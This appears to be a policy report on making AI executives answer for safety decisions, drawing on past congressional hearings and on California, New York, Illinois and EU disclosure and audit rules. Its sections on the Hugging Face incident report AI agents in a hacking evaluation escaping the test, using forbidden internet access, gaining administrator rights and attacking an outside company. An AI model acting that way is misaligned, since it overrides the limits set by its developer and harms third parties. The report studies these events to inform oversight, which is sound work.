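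The transcript in FRONTLINE's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows that all seven executives took the oath and brought technical or manufacturing staff. William Campbell of Philip Morris denied the charge of suppression and said the scientist had published two full papers on related work. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked each executive in turn whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said they believed it was not. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said nicotine did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction".

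According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994), the tobacco executives all acknowledged that blending different tobaccos could adjust the concentration of nicotine, though they denied doing this to keep people smoking. They also reluctantly agreed to hand over their animal research and internal memos. When Johnston refused to hand over anything he considered proprietary, he was threatened with a subpoena.

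The most damaging records reached Congress through a leak. A paralegal who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, had copied several thousand pages of the company's confidential files. According to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, a box of them arrived at the University of California, San Francisco, less than a month after the hearing. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that members of Congress and journalists had received some within days, and that they appeared to contradict the testimony.

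Because the executives had testified under oath, the contradiction was potentially a crime. In December 1994 Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Justice Department to investigate them for perjury and fraud (Meehan (1994), in *Meehan Memo*), and a grand jury later examined the testimony. The department dropped its criminal investigation of the industry in September 1999, after five years and one misdemeanour conviction, of a small company in Oakland, California (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The wording of the answers may be part of the reason, because to convict a witness who says "I believe", a prosecutor has to prove that he believed something else.

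At the same time, the department brought a civil suit against the companies. It used internal documents to support its claim that their chief executives had met at a New York hotel in 1954 and agreed on a long-term public relations campaign (Ogden (1999), in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden*).

Tobacco executives testified before the House again on 29 January 1998, and several agreed under oath that nicotine was addictive, according to Nautilus. This was a change from the companies' position under oath in 1994. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) pointed to admissions by Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, and to newly released internal documents. The companies had also agreed a $368.5 billion settlement with state attorneys general the year before and needed Congress to put it into law. The released documents and the need for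 Congress's support gave the executives good reasons to be candid.

### Toyota and BP, 2010

Akio Toyoda, the president of Toyota, testified on 24 February 2010 about cars that had accelerated without warning. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2010) had invited him six days earlier. The opening statements in the committee's *Toyota Gas Pedals* (2010) show that it already had a good deal of evidence. Drivers had sent the road-safety regulator nearly 2,500 complaints. In an internal document, Toyota officials had boasted of saving $100 million by keeping the regulator from finding a defect. Darrell Issa, the senior Republican, added that after problems with floor mats emerged in 2007, Toyota had shortened the accelerator pedal in Japan but only changed the mats in the United States.

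Toyoda took "full responsibility" in *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010). He said he feared the company had grown too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota president apologizes at House hearing*. This explanation was very general and did not account for the shorter pedals in Japan. The company also promised to fit all its new North American vehicles by the end of 2010 with a system that lets the brake override the accelerator (Reuters' *Toyota chairman Akio Toyoda apologizes to consumers at confressional hearing* (2010)). This promise was more useful, since anyone could check ten months later whether Toyota had kept it.

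Tony Hayward, the chief executive of BP, testified before a congressional committee on 17 June 2010, while oil from the company's Macondo well was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had killed 11 people. This was the committee's fifth hearing on the spill, and the first had already exposed problems with the blowout preventer, the valves meant to seal the well in an emergency (Stupak, 2010, *Opening Statement*).

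The official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Role of BP in the Deepwater Horizon Explosion and Oil Spill* (2013), shows that the committee had prepared thoroughly. The committee had 30,000 pages of BP documents, including Hayward's emails, and had told him by letter which decisions it would ask about. A drilling engineer had called Macondo a "nightmare well". Another had written of one risky choice, "Who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". Waxman, by then the full committee's chair, said he could find no evidence that Hayward, or the two senior executives responsible for the well, had paid any attention to these dangers.

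"None of us yet knows why it happened," Hayward (2010) wrote in his statement. In person, he said he had been out of the loop and had first heard of the well in April, when the drilling team told him it had found oil. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010) described members of both parties as infuriated.

Members heard this as evasion, but it was consistent with the emails. If true, it was also damaging, because Hayward had taken the job promising to focus "like a laser" on safe operations. Together, the documents and his answers made a strong case that warnings about one of BP's most dangerous wells had no way of reaching him. Members might have learned more by asking why.

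### General Motors, 2014

Mary Barra had run General Motors for less than three months when she testified to Congress on 1 and 2 April 2014 about a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position and shut off the engine, and at least 13 people had died. A better part would have cost 57 cents, and GM had taken ten years to recall the cars (AP's *Congress Demands Answers From GM's CEO On Defect* (2014)). Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, said GM had received hundreds of reports of the problem between 2003 and 2014, according to PBS's *Disavowing GM decisions of the past, CEO Barra offers apology*.

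Barra acknowledged that GM had been too slow. In her prepared statement she said she could not explain the delay but would find out and share the answers (Barra (2014), in *Written Testimony of General Motors Chief Executive Officer Mary Barra*). She also told senators she had first learned of the faulty switch on 31 January, after an executive committee had decided on the recall (Fortune (2014)). Investigators could later compare this precise sworn answer about her own knowledge with GM's records.

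One of the most important facts in the case came from a lawsuit against GM by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010. An engineer working for the family compared switches from older and newer cars and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number, which had made the defect much harder to trace.

Barra returned to the House on 18 June with a report by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM had hired to investigate. Geier (2014), in *GM's CEO tells Congress*, reported that Valukas criticised the company's culture but cleared Barra and other senior executives of attempting a cover-up. GM paid for the report, so a sceptic could discount the finding that cleared them. Still, members now had a detailed account of who had known what, which they had lacked at the first hearing, and they could question Barra about it while she was under pressure to act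 on it.

### Boeing, 2019

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, testified on 29 and 30 October 2019 about the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor. The House committee had held three hearings on the aircraft since May (DeFazio and Larsen, 2019, *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Statements from Hearing*).

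Twelve days before the House hearing, Boeing gave the committee a document containing statements by a former Boeing test pilot who had raised concerns about the software in 2016. Boeing (2019) said it had given the same document to "the appropriate investigating authority" earlier that year. At the hearing, the committee also produced a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor (The Washington Post's *House Committee Confronts Boeing CEO with New Documents on 737 Max Safety* (2019)). The Seattle Times' *In five-hour grilling over 737 MAX crashes, House panel reveals Boeing memos* (2019) also attributed the day's startling new evidence to internal documents.

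Muilenburg told senators that he had learned of the pilot's messages before the second crash, but had left them to the company's lawyers and had not known the details until recently. The documents could not show when he had heard of the messages or how little he had done about them.

### What followed the hearings

Much of what happened to these companies afterwards would probably have happened without the testimony.

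| What followed | How far the hearing explains it |
|---|---|
| BP sets up a $20 billion compensation fund (2010) | Not at all: BP agreed to it with the White House the day before |
| BP replaces Hayward (announced July 2010) | Slightly: the oil was still flowing a month after he testified, and he had made several public blunders |
| Toyota pays a $16.4 million fine (April 2010) | Possibly: members had attacked the regulator, which imposed the fine, for doing too little |
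| GM publishes Valukas's findings (June 2014) | Partly: GM had hired him before the hearing, but Barra had promised Congress answers |
| Muilenburg gives up his 2019 bonuses (November 2019) | Largely: members had attacked his pay only days before |
| Boeing dismisses Muilenburg (December 2019) | Partly: the board had already taken away his role as chairman, and the aircraft remained grounded |
| Congress tightens aircraft certification (December 2020) | Partly: the law drew on the committees' investigations, in which his testimony was a small part |

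The clearest effect of Boeing chief executive Dennis Muilenburg's testimony to Congress was on his bonuses. Members of the House committee berated him over his pay, which had risen to $23.4 million in 2018, the year of the first 737 MAX crash (Fortune (2019)). Within a week, Boeing's chairman announced that Muilenburg would forgo his bonuses for the year. Public embarrassment quickly changed something that Muilenburg could decide for himself, but it is much harder to credit the hearing with making any aircraft safer.

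### Studies of hearings and share prices

Researchers have measured how investors respond when companies testify, and their results conflict. They use event studies, which estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved that day and treat the difference between that and their actual movement as the market's reaction.

*A source of new information?*, a University of Texas study, examined 99 listed companies whose representatives testified in 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Testimony lowered the companies' returns, even though investors usually know in advance that a hearing is coming. In contrast, *Market reactions to non-market strategy*, by Ridge, Ingram and colleagues in the *Strategic Management Journal*, found that returns were higher than expected, and more so when the witness was senior, the testimony was long, or the committee had direct authority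 over the subject. It covered 622 appearances by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony*.

The samples may explain the difference. Ridge and colleagues treat testimony as a sign of political influence, which companies compete to obtain. That describes many routine appearances well, including Altman's before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, but it describes Hayward's poorly. Neither study isolates executives whom Congress called after a disaster, and with so few cases it would be difficult to separate the market's reaction to the testimony from its reaction to the disaster.

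Share prices are a weak guide to safety. There seems to be no study comparing the later safety records of companies whose heads testified with those of similar companies whose heads did not. The effect of testimony would be hard to isolate, because the companies Congress summons are usually also facing regulators, lawsuits and angry customers.

### Whether to compel AI executives

In these cases Congress used subpoenas mainly as a threat. It invited the tobacco chiefs and Toyoda to testify, and members turned to a subpoena in 1994 only when Johnston withheld research. The question for AI is therefore whether committees should invite chief executives to answer questions about particular safety decisions and make clear that they will subpoena anyone who refuses.

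The best argument for having chief executives testify is that company reports leave things out, as OpenAI's did on when Altman learned of the Hugging Face incident. Barra and Muilenburg both had to answer questions about when they learned of a problem. A sworn answer also commits the executive to one version of events, which courts, boards and later committees can test. When a decision puts other people at risk, the public is entitled to hear the reasons from the person who had the authority to decide otherwise.

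Critics of such hearings have a good deal of evidence. Campbell called the 1994 session "theater bordering on circus", and parts of the FRONTLINE transcript support this description. Waxman asked about the companies' responsibilities at such length that Campbell replied, "Is there a question, sir?" Members tend to make speeches because they have only a few minutes each and an audience at home. The remedy is to do most of the questioning beforehand in long closed sessions, as House committees did with Jensen Huang, so that members' speeches matter less.

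A well-prepared witness can also say almost nothing. Lawyers write the opening statement and rehearse the answers, and the outcome of the tobacco investigation suggests that executives who stick to opinions are unlikely to be prosecuted for perjury. Getting the documents first helps a committee a great deal but does not guarantee good answers, as Hayward's testimony showed when the committee already had 30,000 pages. A witness can answer "Is your model safe?" with an opinion, but "On what date did you learn that an agent had gained administrator rights?" has a right answer that someone else in the company probably knows.

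Companies will say that testimony could expose secrets. In 1994 this argument mostly served to withhold embarrassing research, but AI developers have a stronger case, because details of sandbox escapes or training methods could help attackers or rivals. Committees can hear such material in closed session and publish an edited transcript. A committee can later vote to release what it heard, though, so working attack methods are best kept out of the written record. Committee staff could inspect them at the company, much as OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records under supervision. A chief executive could answer most of the necessary questions without helping an attacker, including when they knew, who made the decision and how much they were willing to spend on monitoring.

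Court cases are a more serious obstacle. California is suing OpenAI, and anything Altman said to Congress could become evidence against the company. If prosecutors were also investigating, his lawyers might well advise him to invoke the Fifth Amendment. Congress should consult prosecutors before it sets a date, and it should be very reluctant to grant immunity, given what happened in Oliver North's case. But it need not wait for the courts to finish. The Justice Department was already conducting a criminal investigation when Hayward testified, and BP still pleaded guilty in 2012 to crimes that included obstructing Congress by giving a House subcommittee false information about how fast the oil was flowing. The tobacco inquiry lasted five years, and if a committee waited that long to ask about an AI incident, the models involved would no longer be in use.

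The remaining objection is that a subordinate would know more, which is often true. When Tisch tried to hand his speaking time to Alexander Spears, who ran Lorillard's research, Waxman told him, "this is our chance to hear from you". Both men had a point, and the committee could question both Tisch and Spears, who was sitting beside him. Muilenburg likewise testified with the chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division. Technical staff can explain what a system did and when the warnings appeared, ideally in interviews before the chief executive's own. They usually cannot explain why the company chose to monitor some test runs and not others, or why a warning never reached top management. If the chief executive cannot explain these things either, that is worth establishing under oath.

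On this evidence, testimony has been most useful when the committee already had the company's records, asked about a particular decision or date, and could bring the executive back. It has also helped when the company wanted something from Congress, as the tobacco industry did in 1998 and as AI developers asking for federal legislation do now. A committee can control some of these conditions. A committee that has no records and no particular decision in mind would probably learn more from the company's head of security.

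## Laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information

Committees question executives best when they already have the company's records, and a disclosure law can make some of those records available before anyone asks for them. The United States has no federal statute that makes AI developers publish how they manage the dangers of their models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that do.

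California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the remaining differences. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

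The three states use nearly identical definitions, found in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California text in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

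The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

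| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall only on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties apply to those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
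| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
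| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, on the same test | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
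| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
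| Who must sign or be named | No one | Three contacts | Three contacts; the lead auditor signs the audit | No executive; companies outside the EU appoint a representative there |

### The differences that matter

The public disclosure duties in the state laws mostly depend on release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, but giving a model to an outside tester does not count. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so OpenAI would not have had to publish a report on it. The state would have learned of its dangers, if at all, from the periodic summary of risks from internal use. California receives those summaries through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and its public records law does not cover them. In California, a company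 can choose another reasonable schedule in place of the three-month one, while in New York the new office has to agree to the change.

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in length and in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that takes three weeks to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident would probably still meet California's deadline but miss New York's.

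Who receives the report also matters. In Illinois, it goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue. In California, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials but does not have to. In New York, it goes to an office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers fund that office and it can write regulations, so it looks the most like a regulator of the three recipients.

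The state penalties are small. One million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company California can fine, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's or Google's. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under all three laws, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clauses refer only to large developers.

The state laws do not require chief executives to sign anything; the only signature they require is that of the outside auditor in Illinois. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating there. The statement must name three contacts, who answer official inquiries but don't vouch for the company's safety work. A private developer must also list anyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must list only those who own 50% or more. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so it would tell these states less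 about its owners than OpenAI would. An April 2024 draft of SB 1047, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail on how to do this is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety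 and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework, assesses each model against it, and sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The developer always has to consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has to divide responsibility for these risks between its board, its managers and its internal checkers. This comes closer than any American law to specifying who inside a company should answer for a safety decision, though the company chooses those people.

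The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The developer can add details after this initial report. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, have it withdrawn from the European market. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous.

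### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident is a good test of what the law covers. The law defines four types of "critical safety incident".

- **Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody was hurt, so this does not apply.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.** The agents' conduct fits, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. The scale almost certainly does not. On the natural reading the harm has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and no published account of the incident suggests anything close.
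- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** Again, nobody was hurt.
- **Deception by a model.** A frontier model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth form gives the state much of a case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, as the company accepts, and its latest models are very likely above the training threshold. It is harder to say whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", because exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. A prosecutor would want evidence that the agents had disguised what they were doing.

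OpenAI could also point out that the agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. That defence seems weak, because ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models could attack the targets they were given, not whether they would break out of the test and attack another company. It is unclear whether the incident meets the last condition. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company without instructions is some evidence of greater catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not define how large an increase in risk is material.

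If the incident did qualify, the due date depends on when OpenAI "discovered" it.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Due under California's 15 days | Due under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents were using a message board and had forbidden internet access | About 10 June | About 29 May |
| 27 June: responders had traced the activity on the server to the test | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: responders had found the administrator-level break-in | 20 July | 8 July |
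| 20 July: staff had connected the agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July. If OpenAI had reported what staff saw in May, California would have received the report about four weeks before the attack. A report on the findings of 27 June would have been due in California the day before the attack ended. New York's 72-hour rule, which was not yet in force, would have required that report more than a week before the attack began. OpenAI would no doubt argue that it discovered a critical incident only on 20 July, if at all. It made a public announcement the next day, well within California's 15-day limit, but a public post does not count as a filing with the state.

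An early report would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test. An official could have called OpenAI to ask why the run was continuing, which might have brought the matter to senior management.

Under the EU's Code, the five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July. The Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident even if no one is hurt. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so OpenAI could argue that they didn't cover its unreleased research model.

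OpenAI quite possibly had no duty to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents to its home state. This is mostly a fault in the definition, which requires bodily harm or enormous damage for every kind of incident except deception. An AI system that breaks into an outside company may cause neither. A legislature could fix this by adding unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to the list.

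### Enforcement so far

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The events of 2026 give this prediction some support. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it, and of Google's break-ins because a newspaper asked about them. No filing under SB 53 is known to have played a part in either case.

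Californians cannot use the public records law to find out whether OpenAI reported the incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. Few companies train frontier models, so even an anonymous count should be informative. A count of zero for 2026 would suggest that no company had reported an incident that year.

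No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal far more than a filing would, because the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

The European Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Such a request is the usual first step toward enforcement. The company must answer by a deadline, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The House Democrats who sent OpenAI 23 questions, also in August, had no such powers. Answers to the Commission are not normally public, so only the regulator sees them unless a case follows.

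### Companies write the rules they must follow

Critics of these laws object most strongly that each developer sets its own standard. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before release and handles risks from internal use. It does not define what counts as too dangerous or require a particular response. A framework with high thresholds and few commitments would satisfy the law as well as a demanding one, as long as the company published and followed it.

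A worse problem is that companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to make vague promises instead of specific ones. OpenAI cannot break its rule that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, but anyone with the records could check whether staff had followed its 30-minute rule for alarms. Lawyers advising a developer on its legally required framework therefore have good reason to prefer words like "may".

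OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. If a court treated only the Governance Framework as the framework SB 53 requires, a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework might be harder to enforce.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it makes voluntary promises legally binding. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own published safety framework could expect nothing worse than criticism. Now the attorney general can sue over a breach. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so it cannot quietly weaken an inconvenient rule. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. That ban isn't limited to published documents, so it could plausibly cover what a chief executive says in an interview on the company's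 behalf.

SB 53 should make it riskier for a developer to claim protections that it does not have. But its ban on false statements excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a court would fine the company, not the person who made the statement. The ban also does little about a developer that truthfully discloses weak precautions. In that case, the law has to rely on customers, investors, employees and legislators to react to the disclosure.

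A legislature could instead set minimum standards. New York's legislature tried to do so in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced much of the bill with text from California's law. Developers argue, with some justification, that tests for dangerous capabilities change too fast to be written into a statute. That is a better reason to let a regulator set and update the standard, as New York's new office might partly do through its regulations, than to leave the standard to the developer.

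### What the chief executives want from Congress

Altman has changed what he asks of lawmakers more than once since he proposed federal licences in 2023. In June 2026, according to Stanciuc, he argued against compulsory approval and asked for government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. Altman's proposal would have kept the testing voluntary.

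In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The Business Times quotes them as saying that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its builders have aligned it perfectly. Such a limit needs someone with the power to stop a company from exceeding it, which is close to what Altman had opposed in June. The Hugging Face incident came between the two statements and may explain the change.

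Amodei made more specific requests the same day. Besides the risk assessments, waiting period and power to halt models already described, he asked Congress to require that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Some of this would add little to existing law, since SB 53 already makes large developers summarise their risk assessments. The power to halt a model would be new in the United States and would matter more than any of the disclosure rules.

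As reported, both men's published proposals would put new duties on companies and give new powers to government, but they would not make a chief executive sign a statement or answer personally for a false one. Both companies also support three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which lawmakers were trying to attach to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. Those bills would hold back Chinese competitors, so a sceptic can fairly say that some of what the two companies ask of Congress would benefit them.

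### The federal proposals and the states

By early December, members of Congress were circulating several bills and drafts, some with bipartisan support. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. None of the ideas had clear majority support.

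To pass federal rules, the Democrats who take over Congress in January will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord that he and six technology chief executives signed in September is voluntary. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because states had been passing their own laws.

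Lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override those state laws, and this is the main obstacle to passing one. Developers want a single national rule because state requirements differ, for example in their deadlines for reporting incidents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad freeze on state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

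The states have already partly addressed the developers' complaint. All three laws allow a company to report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the state has found that rule at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required audits. Congress could therefore set a strict national rule without overriding the state laws, and developers would in practice have one set of reports to file.

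A weaker federal law that overrode state laws would be a loss. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, Illinois would lose its audits, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline, and the gap in California's definition of an incident would apply nationwide. An override limited to state laws on frontier models would probably leave general laws, such as those on public nuisance, in place, but one covering any state action that concerns AI development could give OpenAI a new defence to California's lawsuit.

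## Auditors, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

The state disclosure laws ban false statements, but someone outside the company has to be able to spot them, which is hard when the company writes the documents and holds the evidence. For example, someone who had read only OpenAI's shorter summary of the Hugging Face incident could not have noticed that it omitted the advice to let the test continue.

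A chief executive who controls all the information about a decision largely controls whether anyone questions it. Auditors, outside investigators and employees can each reduce that control, but auditors and investigators usually work on terms the company has agreed to, and employees who speak up risk their jobs.

### Audits under state law

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, summarises the bill as the legislature passed it. Neither side may have any other financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must see unredacted versions of what the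 company publishes.

Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reads the duty as covering the whole act and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring a narrower audit, of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On that reading, an auditor could check whether staff had kept the promises in the company's framework, but could not fault the company for promising too little. OpenAI might pass such an audit despite failing to monitor every run in which a model could use tools, if its framework had never promised that monitoring.

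The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for AI safety, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. Their report goes to the developer, which must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

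California's Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, and signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. Under SB 813, a state agency will recognise "independent verification organizations" that have the expertise to assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarises the bill as it stood in March, also lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for handling reports of misconduct.

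Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor. But they could help Illinois, because a register of auditors would give its attorney general some basis for judging whether a developer had picked a competent one. An earlier text of SB 813 also let auditors measure a model against "an advanced safety standard" as well as state law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A standard written by someone other than the developer would fill the largest gap in the Illinois audit.

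### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 fits on a single page. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four things:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
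- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The board committee matters most for a chief executive, because it lets directors hear bad news without relying on management. But the accord promises a report to no one outside management except the directors. None of its four commitments involves publishing results or sending them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Ignoring the accord would break no law, although its text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

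### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Financial auditing has faced the same problem for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of income if it objected to the accounts.

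Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took the choice of auditor away from management and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The act also barred audit firms from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards and inspect the firms' work. The table compares these rules with the new AI audits.

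| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company's accounts, since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Detailed public rules | Investors and regulators; inspectors can review the audit itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer's framework, and possibly the rest of the act | The developer; the public sees a summary |
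| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Probably the developer | State law or a recognised standard | Depends on the final rules |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | The company's own controls | A board committee |

Even in the stronger system, the company pays its auditor, and the system's record is mixed. The oversight board's inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because they seem risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

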